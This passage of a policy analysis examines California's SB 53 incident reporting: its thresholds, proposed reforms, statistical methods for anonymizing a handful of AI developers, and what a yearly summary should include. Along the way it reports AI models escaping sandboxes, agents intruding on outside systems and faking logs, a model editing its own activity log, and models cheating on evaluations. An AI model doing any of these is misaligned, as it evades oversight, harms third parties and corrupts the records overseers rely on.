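Cal OES is known to have given a view on only one of these events. The last column applies SB 53's wording to what is publicly known, and no official has endorsed these interpretations.

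| Developer and event | Who made it public | Known harm | Official view | Does it fit a category? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: an early Mythos model broke out of an isolated system in April and went on to reach the internet | Anthropic | None known | None known | Probably not; a researcher had challenged it to break out |
| OpenAI: agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters | Loss of control over the website; no known injury | None known | Probably not, unless the agents also deceived OpenAI |
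| OpenAI: an unreleased model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI, in July | None known | None known | Probably not, unless the model also deceived OpenAI |
| OpenAI: agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Intrusion into company systems; no known injury | Cal OES: "did not meet the threshold" | Arguable under the fourth category because of the faked logs |
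| Anthropic: Claude models entered the systems of three outside organizations | Anthropic, in July | Intrusions; no known injury | None known | Probably not, unless the models also deceived Anthropic |
| Meta: AI systems gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems | Meta, by September | Intrusions; no known injury | None known | Probably not, but few details are public |
| Google | No disclosure as of July | None known | None known | No known event to assess |

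Mission Local also concluded that SB 53 did not cover the German website, Anthropic or Meta incidents, but that was the site's own assessment.

The table is certainly incomplete. According to Random Lengths News, Newsom's November announcement came after dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The table also makes companies that disclose less look safer. KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't prove that nothing had happened, and by September Meta had disclosed incidents. Google's empty row likewise doesn't prove that it had none.

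None of these disclosures is known to have been required by SB 53. Companies volunteered most of them, a victim announced one, and journalists uncovered another. Reuters linked OpenAI to the German website months after the event. If the incident had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have passed long before then.

### What a zero would mean

If Cal OES applies the same reading to the other incidents in the table, its first summary could report zero critical safety incidents for 2026. The count could be higher if a company reported an incident that isn't publicly known, most likely one in which a model deceived its developer during internal use.

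A count of zero would mean that Cal OES had not reviewed any event it considered a critical safety incident. Companies face penalties for failing to report, so a zero would make it somewhat less likely that a large developer knew its model had injured someone. It could also suggest that companies hadn't found many clear cases of dangerous deception.

The same zero could have several less comforting explanations:

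- Models behaved dangerously in ways that the definition leaves out.
- Companies failed to notice incidents that did qualify.
- Companies noticed such incidents but decided that they did not qualify, or broke the law by concealing them.
- Cal OES received reports but had not finished reviewing them, or disagreed that the events qualified.

Nil reports, in which companies state that nothing reportable happened, would at least show who had considered the question.

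Readers would also learn little about trends from a zero. If frontier models broke out of their testing environments ten times in one year and a hundred times in the next, Cal OES could correctly report zero in both years, as long as no escape injured anyone or involved the kind of deception that counts. Readers might then think that safety had held steady.

The number of incidents also doesn't reliably reflect their severity. Heron 4's edits to a log could count as an incident even though the gap lasted only two days and nobody outside Larkmoor suffered. A model that attacked a hundred companies without deceiving its developer or hurting anybody might not count, unless the damage exceeded $1 billion. A reader who uses the number of critical safety incidents to compare two companies' models, or two years, could easily rank the wrong one as safer.

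### The case for a narrow threshold

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the current limits, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Newsom's office added that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

The case for excluding ordinary cyberattacks has some merit. AI companies face phishing and data theft, as other companies do, and reports about these would take up reviewers' time without revealing much about AI. They would also make the yearly total harder to interpret, because a rise might reflect a wave of phishing emails. California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED notes, so the public can learn about some attacks from the companies themselves.

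But in the Hugging Face case, AI models carried out the attack. Legislators could require developers to report unauthorized attacks by their own models without also requiring reports of routine attacks on the developers, so Cal OES's argument doesn't justify excluding this kind of event.

Arnold and Llerena also doubt that the reporting burden justifies such a high threshold. A company has to provide only a few basic facts, so they think the state can ask for them more often and keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. They seem right about the burden on companies, though a wider definition would still give Cal OES more reports to review.

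### Proposals to widen reporting

Arnold and Llerena would base the reporting criteria on what officials need to learn. Companies would report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose safety or security failures. Model theft and loss of control would count even if nobody was harmed. Agencies would have limited power to adjust these criteria by regulation, since an event that is surprising this year may be well understood in two years.

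On 21 August, OpenAI also called on California to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would look for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget. This closely describes what happened to Hugging Face. The most direct effect would be on what companies discover. The state's count would not rise unless legislators also required companies to report what they found.

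OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, considers what it might gain from the change. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, said monitoring requirements could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors that would struggle to pay for them, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI's possible commercial motive is a reason to look carefully at which companies the rules would cover, but it doesn't make the monitoring less useful.

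Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked for advice on changing the definition so that a loss of control like the one in the Hugging Face case would count as a critical safety incident, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). SB 53 already has a loss-of-control category, so the main change would be to drop or weaken the requirement of death or bodily injury. Legislators would then need to define loss of control, which Arnold and Llerena warn is difficult. A definition that covered every model that exceeded its instructions might require companies to report thousands of trivial events, while one limited to models that nobody could stop might still exclude the Hugging Face attack.

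The expert recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio. That would be shorter than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Officials could respond sooner, and fewer incidents from late December would be counted in the following year's summary.

But a company often knows very little after 48 hours. OpenAI and outside investigators were still establishing basic facts about the July attack weeks later. Arnold and Llerena think that many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, could have more relaxed deadlines so that companies can deal with the problem first. Where reporting quickly would interfere with the response, they suggest a simple notice followed by a fuller report. A 48-hour deadline could fit with this approach if the first report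 were brief and the law required an update. SB 53 allows amended reports but doesn't require them, so a summary based on early reports could repeat companies' first mistakes.

At an oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan said her caucus would put forward a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with them to put "full incident reporting" into law.

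A wider definition would make future summaries more informative but harder to compare with the first one. If Cal OES reported zero incidents for 2026 and thirty for a later year under a new law, the increase might come entirely from the change in definition. Cal OES could make the comparison somewhat easier by also counting how many of the thirty would have qualified under the 2025 definition.

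## Hiding company identities when there are few companies

SB 53 does not define "anonymized" or set a numerical standard for it, such as a minimum number of companies behind a figure or a limit on how closely a reader could estimate one company's share of a total. Removing names would be enough if thousands of companies reported incidents, but with only a few frontier developers, a reader may be able to work out which company is being described.

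Government statisticians have long had this problem with business surveys, because the total sales of a small industry can reveal the sales of its largest firm. Statistical Policy Working Paper 22, the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), is a standard American account of their methods. The committee has since revised it as an online Data Protection Toolkit. The recommendations are for federal agencies, so Cal OES doesn't have to follow them, but it could use the same tests.

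### Testing a figure before printing it

The simplest test is whether a total has a minimum number of contributors. If only two companies contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly. Some federal agencies therefore require at least three contributors, and others require five.

A minimum number of contributors doesn't help much when one is far larger than the rest. If three developers lose $9 million, $2 million and $1 million in incidents, an agency that publishes the $12 million total is mostly reporting one company's losses.

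Agencies use a dominance rule for such cases. They withhold a total if the largest n contributors account for k percent or more of it. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology (1994) cites a 1989 policy of the Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, which required at least three observations and did not let any respondent make up 60% or more of a published total without giving written permission. The $9 million loss is 75% of the total, so the total would fail the 60% limit.

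The p-percent rule deals more directly with what a competitor could work out. Let T be the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the second largest. The total is unsafe if:

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) · x₁

The left side is the total minus the two largest contributions. The second-largest contributor is in the best position to estimate the largest contribution, and this remainder limits its accuracy. In the example, that company subtracts its own $2 million from the $12 million total to find that the other two lost $10 million between them. The rule assumes that the company can already estimate the smallest loss to within 100%, so it puts that loss between zero and $2 million. The largest loss must then be between $8 million and $10 million, which is within $1 million of the truth.

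An agency that sets p at 15 requires a possible error of at least 15% of the largest loss, or $1.35 million. The remainder is only $1 million, so the total is unsafe. At p = 10, the minimum would be $0.9 million and the total would pass. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) illustrates the rule with p = 10, but it also refers to a minimum of five contributors for business surveys, and this total has only three.

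A dominance rule can miss cases that fail the p-percent rule. If the losses were $5.8 million, $4.1 million and $0.1 million, no company would reach 60% of the $10 million total. But the second company could subtract its own loss from the total and learn that the largest loss was at most $5.9 million, which is within 2% of the actual figure. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology prefers the p-percent rule partly because a single dominance rule protects companies unevenly.

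The committee also advises agencies to publish the type of rule they use but keep the value of p secret. If readers can calculate from the rest of a table that a withheld figure lies between 80 and 120, and they know that the agency protects each figure by exactly 20% either way, they can conclude that the figure is 100.

### Six developers and four incidents

Now imagine that SB 53 applies to six frontier developers, A to F, and that Cal OES reviews four incidents in a year. Company A is Larkmoor. Only Cal OES can see the full table:

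| | A | B | C | D, E and F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception of the developer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Loss of control causing injury | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The total of four incidents meets the three-company minimum because A, B and C all contributed. It also passes the other tests. A accounts for only half of the incidents, and removing A's two and B's one leaves one, which is well above 15% of A's two. Cal OES could therefore publish the total of four critical safety incidents.

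Cal OES could publish the total but not the figures for the two categories. The injury figure fails because only A had an incident that caused injury. The deception figure passes by itself, but a reader could subtract it from the total to get the injury figure, so Cal OES would have to withhold it too. Statisticians call this second omission complementary suppression.

A different mix of incidents wouldn't help. Two categories with three companies in each would need at least six incidents, and there are only four. If all four fell into one category, the table would meet the three-company minimum, but anyone who knew that a company had reported an incident would also know what kind it was. The Social Security Administration's rules prohibit tables like this, in which one cell equals the total for its row or column. Splitting the four incidents by month or by internal use has the same problem.

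Even the total is unsafe if Cal OES chooses a minimum of five companies, or if B and C share their counts. Together, B and C can subtract their own two incidents and learn that the other developers had exactly two. The general form of the p-percent rule accounts for such a coalition by subtracting the partners' combined contributions in place of x₂. Here the remainder is zero, so the total is unsafe at any value of p.

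Cal OES should also be careful about adding that three companies had incidents. B would then know that the two other companies had three incidents between them, so one of them had two. According to the Government Analysis Function, British statisticians working under the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 should not reveal the exact number of businesses behind a figure if that number is below five.

Under California's current definition, only one or two companies may well have a reportable incident in a given year. A three-company minimum would then prevent Cal OES from publishing even the total. Cal OES could instead write that fewer than three companies had reported incidents, which would at least distinguish that year from one with no reported incidents.

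Cal OES might object that these rules are too strict for counts. Agencies generally don't treat counts of businesses as sensitive, because so much about a business is already public. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology notes that the National Agricultural Statistics Service doesn't suppress counts in its Census of Agriculture, although it withholds amounts that come from fewer than three farms. But a farm's existence is rarely secret, whereas a developer's incident may well be, and a count of one company with an incident is much closer to an accusation than a count of one farm.

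### From an anonymous sentence to a company's name

The tests apply to figures, but a summary may also describe incidents in words. One detail can then be enough for reidentification. Take this invented sentence about Larkmoor's logging incident:

> In May 2026, a model in internal use tampered with its activity log, four months before its developer released it.

A reader could identify Larkmoor in three steps:

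1. The reader starts with the six developers. In a survey, an outsider often can't be sure that a particular company took part. Here, every frontier developer has to report its critical safety incidents, so the company is very probably one of the six.
2. SB 53 requires developers to publish the release date of each new frontier model, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains. The reader checks six websites and finds that only Larkmoor and company D released a model in September 2026.
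3. A journalist asks both companies about the incident. D says publicly that none of its models has ever tampered with a log. Larkmoor declines to comment.

D had a good reason to speak, because the report had made it one of two suspects. Once D spoke, Larkmoor's silence looked like an admission, even though Cal OES had never printed a name and nobody had leaked anything.

The reader could still be wrong. D's staff might not have known about an incident at their own company, or D's lawyers might have interpreted "tampered" more narrowly than Cal OES did. The public would then blame Larkmoor for D's incident, and Cal OES could hardly correct the mistake without identifying D.

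Cal OES could have kept all six companies as possible matches by leaving out the release. It could find such details before publication by having someone who hasn't seen the filings read the draft and try to name the companies using only public information. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology recommends a similar test for files of individual records, in which agencies try to match their own data with outside sources.

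This check can't hide the identity of a company whose incident is already famous. If the Hugging Face attack had qualified, most readers would have recognized almost any useful description of it. Cal OES could still avoid confirming facts that OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

### Comparing one report with another

Two reports that are safe separately can be unsafe together. In an example from the Government Analysis Function, one table counts people aged 15 to 19 and another counts people aged 15 to 18. A reader can find the number aged 19 by subtraction, which statisticians call differencing.

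Readers can learn more when a report gives averages as well as counts. Suppose Cal OES's first report gives four incidents for 2026 and says that companies reported them an average of 10 days after they happened. A year later, Cal OES restates the 2026 figures to include an incident at company D that it reviewed late. The new figures are five incidents and an average of 14 days. Both sets of figures meet the three-company minimum.

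Four incidents at an average of 10 days total 40 days, and five at an average of 14 total 70, so the added incident must have reached Cal OES 30 days after it happened. Given the 15-day deadline, the company either took at least 15 days to notice the incident or reported it late. A reader now knows something unflattering about one company and can start looking for its name.

A similar problem arises when an agency changes which figures it withholds. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology warns that a third party may identify a respondent's data by comparing which figures are missing from preliminary and final tables. For regular publications, it suggests planning a standard suppression pattern and using it each time.

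From 2028, readers may also be able to compare California's report with New York's. Suppose company F does no business in New York, while the other five developers report to both states. If California counts five incidents for 2027 and New York counts four, the extra one may well be F's. The reader couldn't be certain, because the agencies could have classified an incident differently or reviewed it in different years.

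The states could also describe the same incident with different details. If Larkmoor had another logging incident in 2027, California might mention that the developer later released the model in September, which leaves Larkmoor and D as candidates. New York might mention that the model was working in a Nevada data center, which leaves Larkmoor and E. A reader who compared the two reports could identify Larkmoor, since it is the only company that fits both.

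The committee recommends that agencies with overlapping data cooperate and define their categories consistently. Cal OES and New York's office could agree on what each publishes about an incident reported to both. But California's list of permitted recipients for full filings doesn't clearly include other states' agencies, so New York's office may be freer to send its filings to Cal OES than Cal OES is to send its own to New York.

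### The FDIC's list of problem banks

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at American banks, has faced this problem. Every quarter it publishes the number of "problem banks" and their combined assets, but not their names. Problem banks are generally those with one of the two worst ratings from their regulators.

In the last quarter of 2021, the number of problem banks fell from 46 to 44. The ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported that this was the lowest level on record. But the banks' total assets rose from $50.6 billion to $170.2 billion, which suggested that a very large bank had joined the list.

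Outsiders began to guess which bank it was, much as the reader did with Larkmoor. The increase was $119.6 billion. The FDIC hadn't published how many banks joined and how many left, so bankregblog's *The Problem Bank Mystery* estimated the new bank's assets at roughly $115 billion to $125 billion. Calculated Risk's *Q1 2022 Update Unofficial Problem Bank* (2022) counted six insured institutions with between $115 billion and $130 billion in assets.

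To choose among the candidates, bankregblog looked at public enforcement actions. It also considered banks involved in mergers less likely, because regulators are unlikely to approve a merger involving a poorly rated bank. Its best guess was USAA Federal Savings Bank, which had about $117.4 billion in assets and a series of fines for compliance failures. Experts also speculated about the cause and thought a management problem was likely, according to Seay (2022).

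The guess about USAA has no known public confirmation. The blog post also named another candidate, MUFG Union Bank, which had $127 billion in assets and a recent enforcement action. One bank of this size was enough to explain the increase, so at least one of the two was probably wrongly suspected. American Banker's *A big bank is in trouble and no one knows which one* quoted an observer who said that naming the bank would hurt it in the market, but leaving it unnamed would lead to speculation that hurt more firms.

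Later figures let readers follow the unnamed bank. In the next quarter the list had 40 banks with $173.1 billion in assets, according to S&P Global (2022), so the large bank was probably still on it. Bloomberg's *FDIC says problem bank list grew by 8 lenders last quarter* reported that in a later quarter the list had 52 banks with only $66.3 billion in total, so a bank with $120 billion could no longer have been on it.

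A dominance test would have flagged the 2021 total, because a bank with $120 billion would have made up about 70% of the $170.2 billion, over the 60% limit that the Economic Research Service used. The FDIC could have prevented most of the guessing by publishing only the number of banks, but readers would then have seen a record low and no sign that such a large bank was in trouble. Outsiders' records wouldn't have revealed it either. Calculated Risk's *Q4 2022 Update Unofficial Problem Bank* (2023) shows that an unofficial list, which names banks, had 57 of them at the end of 2021, with combined assets of $56.6 billion, too little to include a $120 billion bank.

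Cal OES would face the same choice if it published total damage alongside the number of incidents. Readers would learn from the total that one incident was far worse than the others, but that could also let them identify the company.

### What each remedy costs the reader

Cal OES has several ways to protect companies A, B and C, and the reader loses something different with each.

| Remedy | What Cal OES could print | What the reader loses |
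|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Four incidents, with both categories withheld | What kinds of incident happened |
| Broader categories | Four incidents involving deception or injury | The difference between an altered log and an injured person |
| Ranges | Three to five incidents | Small changes from year to year |
| Multi-year pooling | A three-year total for each category, if at least three companies contributed to each | The year in which incidents happened, and any recent trend |
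| Delay | The total now and further details in two years | The chance to respond while the details are current |

Suppression can remove much of a table. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology gives an invented example with 16 cells, six of them sensitive. The first attempt withholds nine cells, but a reader can add two rows, subtract two columns and recover one of the sensitive figures exactly. Withholding a different set of nine cells prevents this. The Government Analysis Function suggests that statisticians consider not supplying a table if they would have to suppress more than 60% of it. In the six-developer example, Cal OES would have to suppress both categories.

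Broader categories at least keep every incident in the table. They work best if Cal OES chooses them before it sees the year's reports and keeps them from year to year. If it merged deception with injury one year and separated them the next, readers couldn't compare the two years, and they might infer from the change that more companies had reported injuries.

Ranges are more useful for money than for small counts. If Cal OES reported losses of "$10 million to $25 million" instead of $12 million, the company that lost $2 million could work out only that the others lost a combined $8 million to $23 million. That protects the $9 million loss fairly well. But total losses could then double to $24 million the next year without changing the published range.

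Some agencies round counts at random instead. Under one method in the working paper, an agency rounding to multiples of five would report a count of four as five 80% of the time and as zero 20% of the time. This is tolerable in a table of thousands of people, but in a report on AI incidents it could lead legislators to believe that a year with four incidents had none.

Pooling several years can add incidents without adding companies. If Larkmoor is the only developer whose models injure anyone in 2026, 2027 and 2028, a three-year injury total still comes from one company and still fails to hide its identity. Pooled periods also shouldn't overlap, because a reader could subtract the 2026–2027 total from the 2026–2028 total to get the figure for 2028 alone. And if legislators widen the definition of a critical safety incident during a pooled period, the total would mix two definitions.

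Delay mainly reduces the harm to a company from being identified. By 2029, Larkmoor will probably have fixed its logging program, and its rivals will have less use for an account of how it worked. But the release date of Heron 4 will still be online, and lawsuits or former employees may have supplied more clues by then. Delay therefore protects technical details better than it hides a company's name.

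Another option is to ask the company's permission, so that readers lose little information. According to the working paper, some agencies obtain written waivers before publishing sensitive figures, and this is most useful for small tables that need only a few waivers. Larkmoor might agree if it had already published its own account. It isn't clear that Cal OES could accept a waiver, though, because subdivision (g) has no exception for companies that consent. Companies would also be more likely to agree when an incident made them look competent, so the incidents described in most detail could give readers too favorable an impression.

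A wider reporting duty, like the one Jefferson Public Radio described among the November recommendations, would increase the number of incidents in each figure. Some breakdowns would then be safe to publish, especially for events that happen at most developers. But the tests depend on how many companies contribute incidents and how evenly the incidents are spread among them, so thirty incidents could be as hard to anonymize as four if one developer had most of them.

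## What to put in the report

SB 53 lets Cal OES decide almost everything that goes in its report. Regulators in other fields have faced the same choices. European agencies publish anonymized yearly summaries of incidents in telecoms and finance, and a US cybersecurity law will require quarterly ones.

### Summaries in telecoms, finance and cybersecurity

European telecom operators report significant security incidents, mostly outages, to national authorities. The authorities send the largest ones to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which anonymizes and combines them. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counted 188 incidents for 2024 and sorted them by cause, service affected and how much service customers lost.

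Article 22 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is more specific about contents. It requires a yearly report on major computer and network incidents at financial companies, covering at least the number of incidents, their nature, their effect on companies or clients, the remedies and the costs. The three EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, known as the European Supervisory Authorities, published the first edition in 2026. Their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* covers 3,383 incidents.

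The American example is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to publish quarterly reports with "aggregated, anonymized observations, findings, and recommendations" (govinfo, *Title 6—Domestic Security*). CISA can't base any of them on mandatory company reports yet, because companies don't have to file until a final rule takes effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for that rule, sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and was still waiting on 10 November. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

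| | Telecoms (ENISA) | Finance (DORA) | US critical infrastructure (CIRCIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 40 of the European Electronic Communications Code, which the NIS2 Directive repealed from 18 October 2024 | Article 22 of DORA | Title 6, section 681a of the US Code |
| Edition | Data for 2024, published July 2025 | Data for 2025, published June 2026 | None yet under the mandatory rules |
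| Main contents | Number of incidents, causes, services affected, user hours lost | Number of incidents, types, causes, effects on clients, remedies, costs | Observations, findings and recommendations |
| What readers don't get | Names of operators; smaller incidents | Names of most companies; incidents without a final report; time to detection | Totals, unless CISA chooses to include them |

CISA could meet its public reporting duty without publishing any numbers. It must brief congressional leaders each month on how many required and how many voluntary reports it has received, and summarize how the government has used them. The public reports may draw on the unclassified parts of those briefings, but they don't have to.

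These agencies also deal with far more companies than Cal OES does, which makes any one company harder to identify. The DORA figures imply that about 19,000 financial companies are subject to the law. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. Cal OES can therefore copy these agencies' categories more easily than their level of detail.

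### Counts by type and severity

The report can start with a count of incidents, but the count can be misleading without a measure of severity. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of European telecom incidents rose from 156 to 188, which alone would have suggested that the networks were getting worse. Over the same period, however, the service that customers lost fell by more than half, from 3,906 million user hours to 1,743 million. A user hour is one customer without service for one hour, so an outage that affects two million people for three hours counts as six million user hours.

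Weighting incidents by severity also changes which causes look important. In Naydenov and colleagues' figures, system failures caused 60% of the incidents in 2024 but less than a third of the lost user hours. Natural events such as floods and storms caused 13% of the incidents but more than a third of the lost hours.

Critical safety incidents have no equally convenient unit. Cal OES could count injuries, outside organizations whose systems a model entered, or hours before staff regained control, but a reportable act of deception may involve none of these. A three-level scale would probably work better, separating incidents that injured someone, incidents that had other effects outside the company, and incidents that staff contained. ENISA has a separate category for near misses, such as an attack that ends up in a decoy network. Larkmoor's two-day gap in a log would belong at the lowest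 level.

The author also has to decide what counts as one incident. Under DORA, each company seriously affected by an event files its own report, and the European Supervisory Authorities warn that one failure at a shared supplier can add dozens of incidents to the total. If a flaw in one cloud provider's software let models at three AI developers escape, Cal OES could count three incidents or one. Either count is defensible, but readers need to know which it chose.

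Even simple figures need checking before publication. The 2024 telecom report's summary gives 52 incidents caused by third parties for 2023, but a later chapter gives 38, so the increase to 65 in 2024 was either 25% or more than 70%. When filings are confidential, readers can't consult them to find out which figure is right, and an error like this may go uncorrected for years.

### Internal use and timing

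Cal OES's form already includes a question on whether an incident arose from internal use, so a breakdown by internal and customer use would take almost no work to compile. It would be useful because the public has few other sources on internal use. Arnold and Llerena expect that developers will usually have more capable models inside the company than on the market, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Knowing which kind of use caused most incidents could help legislators decide whether to look at what companies do before release or at the safeguards on released products.

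Timing is harder, because two delays matter and the form has only one date field. Larkmoor's incident happened on 12 May, an engineer discovered it on 14 May, and the company reported it on 26 May. The two days before discovery depended on how well Larkmoor monitored its models, and the 12 days after discovery depended on how quickly it prepared its report. Another company might take 12 days to notice an incident and two days to report it. Its report would also arrive 14 days after the incident, even though its monitoring was much weaker.

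Cal OES would need the date of discovery to separate the delays. It could add the question to its form, or at least ask the company when reviewing a report. Arnold and Llerena also want to know how long a company took to bring an incident under control after noticing it. This third interval would help readers judge whether staff could stop a misbehaving model or had to wait until it finished.

The DORA report shows the problem with leaving out detection times. In it, the European Supervisory Authorities suggest several times that timely detection helped limit the damage from incidents, but they don't say how long detection took. They may be right, but readers can't tell from the small number of customers affected whether companies detected problems quickly or the problems were minor to begin with.

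### Causes and remedies

Engineers at other companies can probably learn more from the causes of incidents than from the totals. In the European telecom figures for 2024, cut cables were the most common technical cause, with 41 incidents. Faulty software changes caused fewer incidents but more lost service, with 515 million user hours lost compared with 331 million for cut cables. An operator deciding between tougher cable ducts and better software testing can use these figures without knowing which companies had the failures.

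Cal OES could use a similar list for AI. It might include:

- a model that had more access than its task required
- a flaw in the sandbox
- logs that the model could edit
- instructions or rewards that encouraged the model to break rules
- staff who missed or ignored an earlier warning

An incident often has several causes, so the figures for each cause may add up to more than the number of incidents. The European reports allow this and explain it to readers.

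Finding the cause of an incident takes time. A financial company under DORA files a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, a fuller report within another 72 hours, and a final report with the cause up to a month after that. The European Supervisory Authorities used only incidents with a final report by 5 February 2026, which excluded about 15% of the incidents companies had reported for 2025. They left these out to avoid publishing early guesses and incidents that companies might later downgrade.

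California doesn't require a final report, and Cal OES may have to publish its summary within days of the end of the year. The agency could include recent incidents in the total, label their causes as provisional, and correct them a year later. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also write in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. A better summary partly depends on that, because Cal OES can only total the causes that are reported to it.

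Descriptions of remedies are useful if they are specific. The DORA report mentions better monitoring, more testing, and changes to system settings, most of which a reader could have guessed. It doesn't include how many companies made each change or whether the same problem came back. Cal OES could report how many incidents led a developer to remove a model's access to a tool, or how many followed a similar incident at the same company. The second figure would show whether companies learn from their mistakes, though with only a few developers it might also identify one of them.

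Costs seem less worth including. Nearly 40% of the DORA incidents supposedly had no costs, and another 15% had a blank in that field. The European Supervisory Authorities suspect that some companies left out staff time, which they should have counted. Some companies also entered dates in the field for money recovered. Costs would be an even weaker measure of how serious AI incidents are, because a dangerous act of deception may cost the developer nothing.

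### Accounts of single incidents

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, the confidential scheme that Bommasani and colleagues cited, publishes de-identified accounts of individual events rather than totals. A pilot who reads how another crew misheard an instruction can watch for the same mistake. Totals would be less useful because reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports is poor evidence of how often something happens.

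The method suits aviation because many crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes, and an account of a misheard instruction could fit thousands of pilots. An account of an AI model that escaped a sandbox might fit only six companies. SB 53's requirement for aggregated information may also rule out an account of a single filing. Cal OES could avoid both problems with a composite account that describes only what incidents at several companies had in common. For example, it might explain how models at three developers had found a way to edit their own logs, without the dates or tasks that would distinguish the cases.

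Agencies can also combine statistics with short accounts of individual incidents. SecurityWeek described an earlier edition of ENISA's report that did this. It said that incidents caused by natural events lasted about 36 hours on average, for example, and it described individual incidents such as an overload that interrupted internet telephone service. Readers could see from the averages which problems were serious and learn from the accounts how they happened.

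The report could also cover events that are already public. The DORA report names two to explain peaks in its monthly figures: a hardware fault on 27 February 2025 that stopped the eurozone's main system for large payments for about 10 hours, and the blackout in Spain and Portugal that April. It also mentions two events in May that affected several companies, but doesn't identify or describe them. Cal OES could likewise describe a famous AI incident from public sources, as long as it didn't reveal whether the company had filed a report about it.

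Published evaluations of AI models give some idea of what an anonymous account can achieve. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". In one case, a model was supposed to update a web app but took a screenshot of a fake version instead. Arnold and Llerena don't name the model or its developer, but an engineer who reads their account can start checking whether her own models' screenshots are genuine.

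The same reader can't tell from "routinely" how often the models cheated, or whether the cheating was common to every developer's models or mostly came from one. An evaluator could supply both facts without naming developers by writing, say, that four of five models cheated on at least a tenth of the tasks. An evaluator can make this comparison more easily than Cal OES because it can give every model the same test, while Cal OES has to work with whatever each company noticed and chose to describe.

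### Denominators

The number of incidents may rise just because companies use AI more. Suppose developers ran their models for 20 million hours in 2026 and had four incidents, then ran them for 100 million hours in 2027 and had ten. The count more than doubled, but the rate fell from 0.2 to 0.1 incidents per million hours. Legislators should see both figures, because the public faced more incidents in total even though each hour of use became safer.

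The simplest denominator for an incident rate is the number of companies. The DORA report gives 0.18 major incidents per financial company, with 0.57 for banks and 0.23 for payment companies. It warns against treating these rates as measures of risk, partly because many small banks share the same computer systems and fail together. For California, incidents per developer would be even less helpful. Readers given four incidents and six developers can calculate the rate themselves, and it counts a company with one rarely used model the same as a company with millions of users.

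Hours of use would be better if Cal OES defined them carefully. One copy of a model working for an hour could count as one hour, so the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case would have accumulated about 1,200 hours in an hour. But SB 53's incident form doesn't include this information, and developers may regard it as a trade secret. If one company accounted for most of the hours, even the combined total could reveal information about its business. Cal OES might have to start with something public, such as the number of new frontier models released that year.

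### Nil reports

Under SB 53, Cal OES can't tell a company that had no incidents from one that ignored the law, because neither sends anything. If nil reports were required, someone at the first company would have to consider the question and state in writing that nothing reportable happened. If the second company sent nothing, Cal OES would know to contact it. If it sent a false nil report, that document could be used against it later.

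The DORA figures show why a lack of reports is hard to interpret. Banks reported more incidents per company than payment companies did, and together the two groups accounted for more than three quarters of the total. The European Supervisory Authorities think one reason may be that both have had to report major incidents since 2018 under an earlier law. Other financial companies may have had fewer incidents, or just less practice at reporting them. Nil reports would show which companies had at least looked for incidents, though an inexperienced company could still miss one and honestly report none.

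The main objection to nil reports is the paperwork, and federal regulators have stopped requiring them from vehicle makers. But there are few frontier developers, and each would file only a short form once or twice a year. SB 53 doesn't require the form, so Cal OES could only ask for it, and a company could decline. New York's office has broader rulemaking power and may be able to require nil reports by regulation.

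Cal OES should be careful about publishing how many developers reported no incidents. If six developers answered and three reported none, readers would know that the other three had incidents, which could help one of those three work out another's count. Cal OES can avoid this by asking every developer for a year-end statement, whether or not it had incidents, and publishing only how many answered.

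### The agency's own record

Readers can't interpret the number of incidents without knowing what Cal OES did with the reports it received. If it received 40 reports and reviewed 10, the incident count mainly reflects how many staff it had. Four figures would cover most of this: reports received, reports reviewed, reports passed to other authorities, and findings withheld from the public. The first two would also show whether a backlog was growing.

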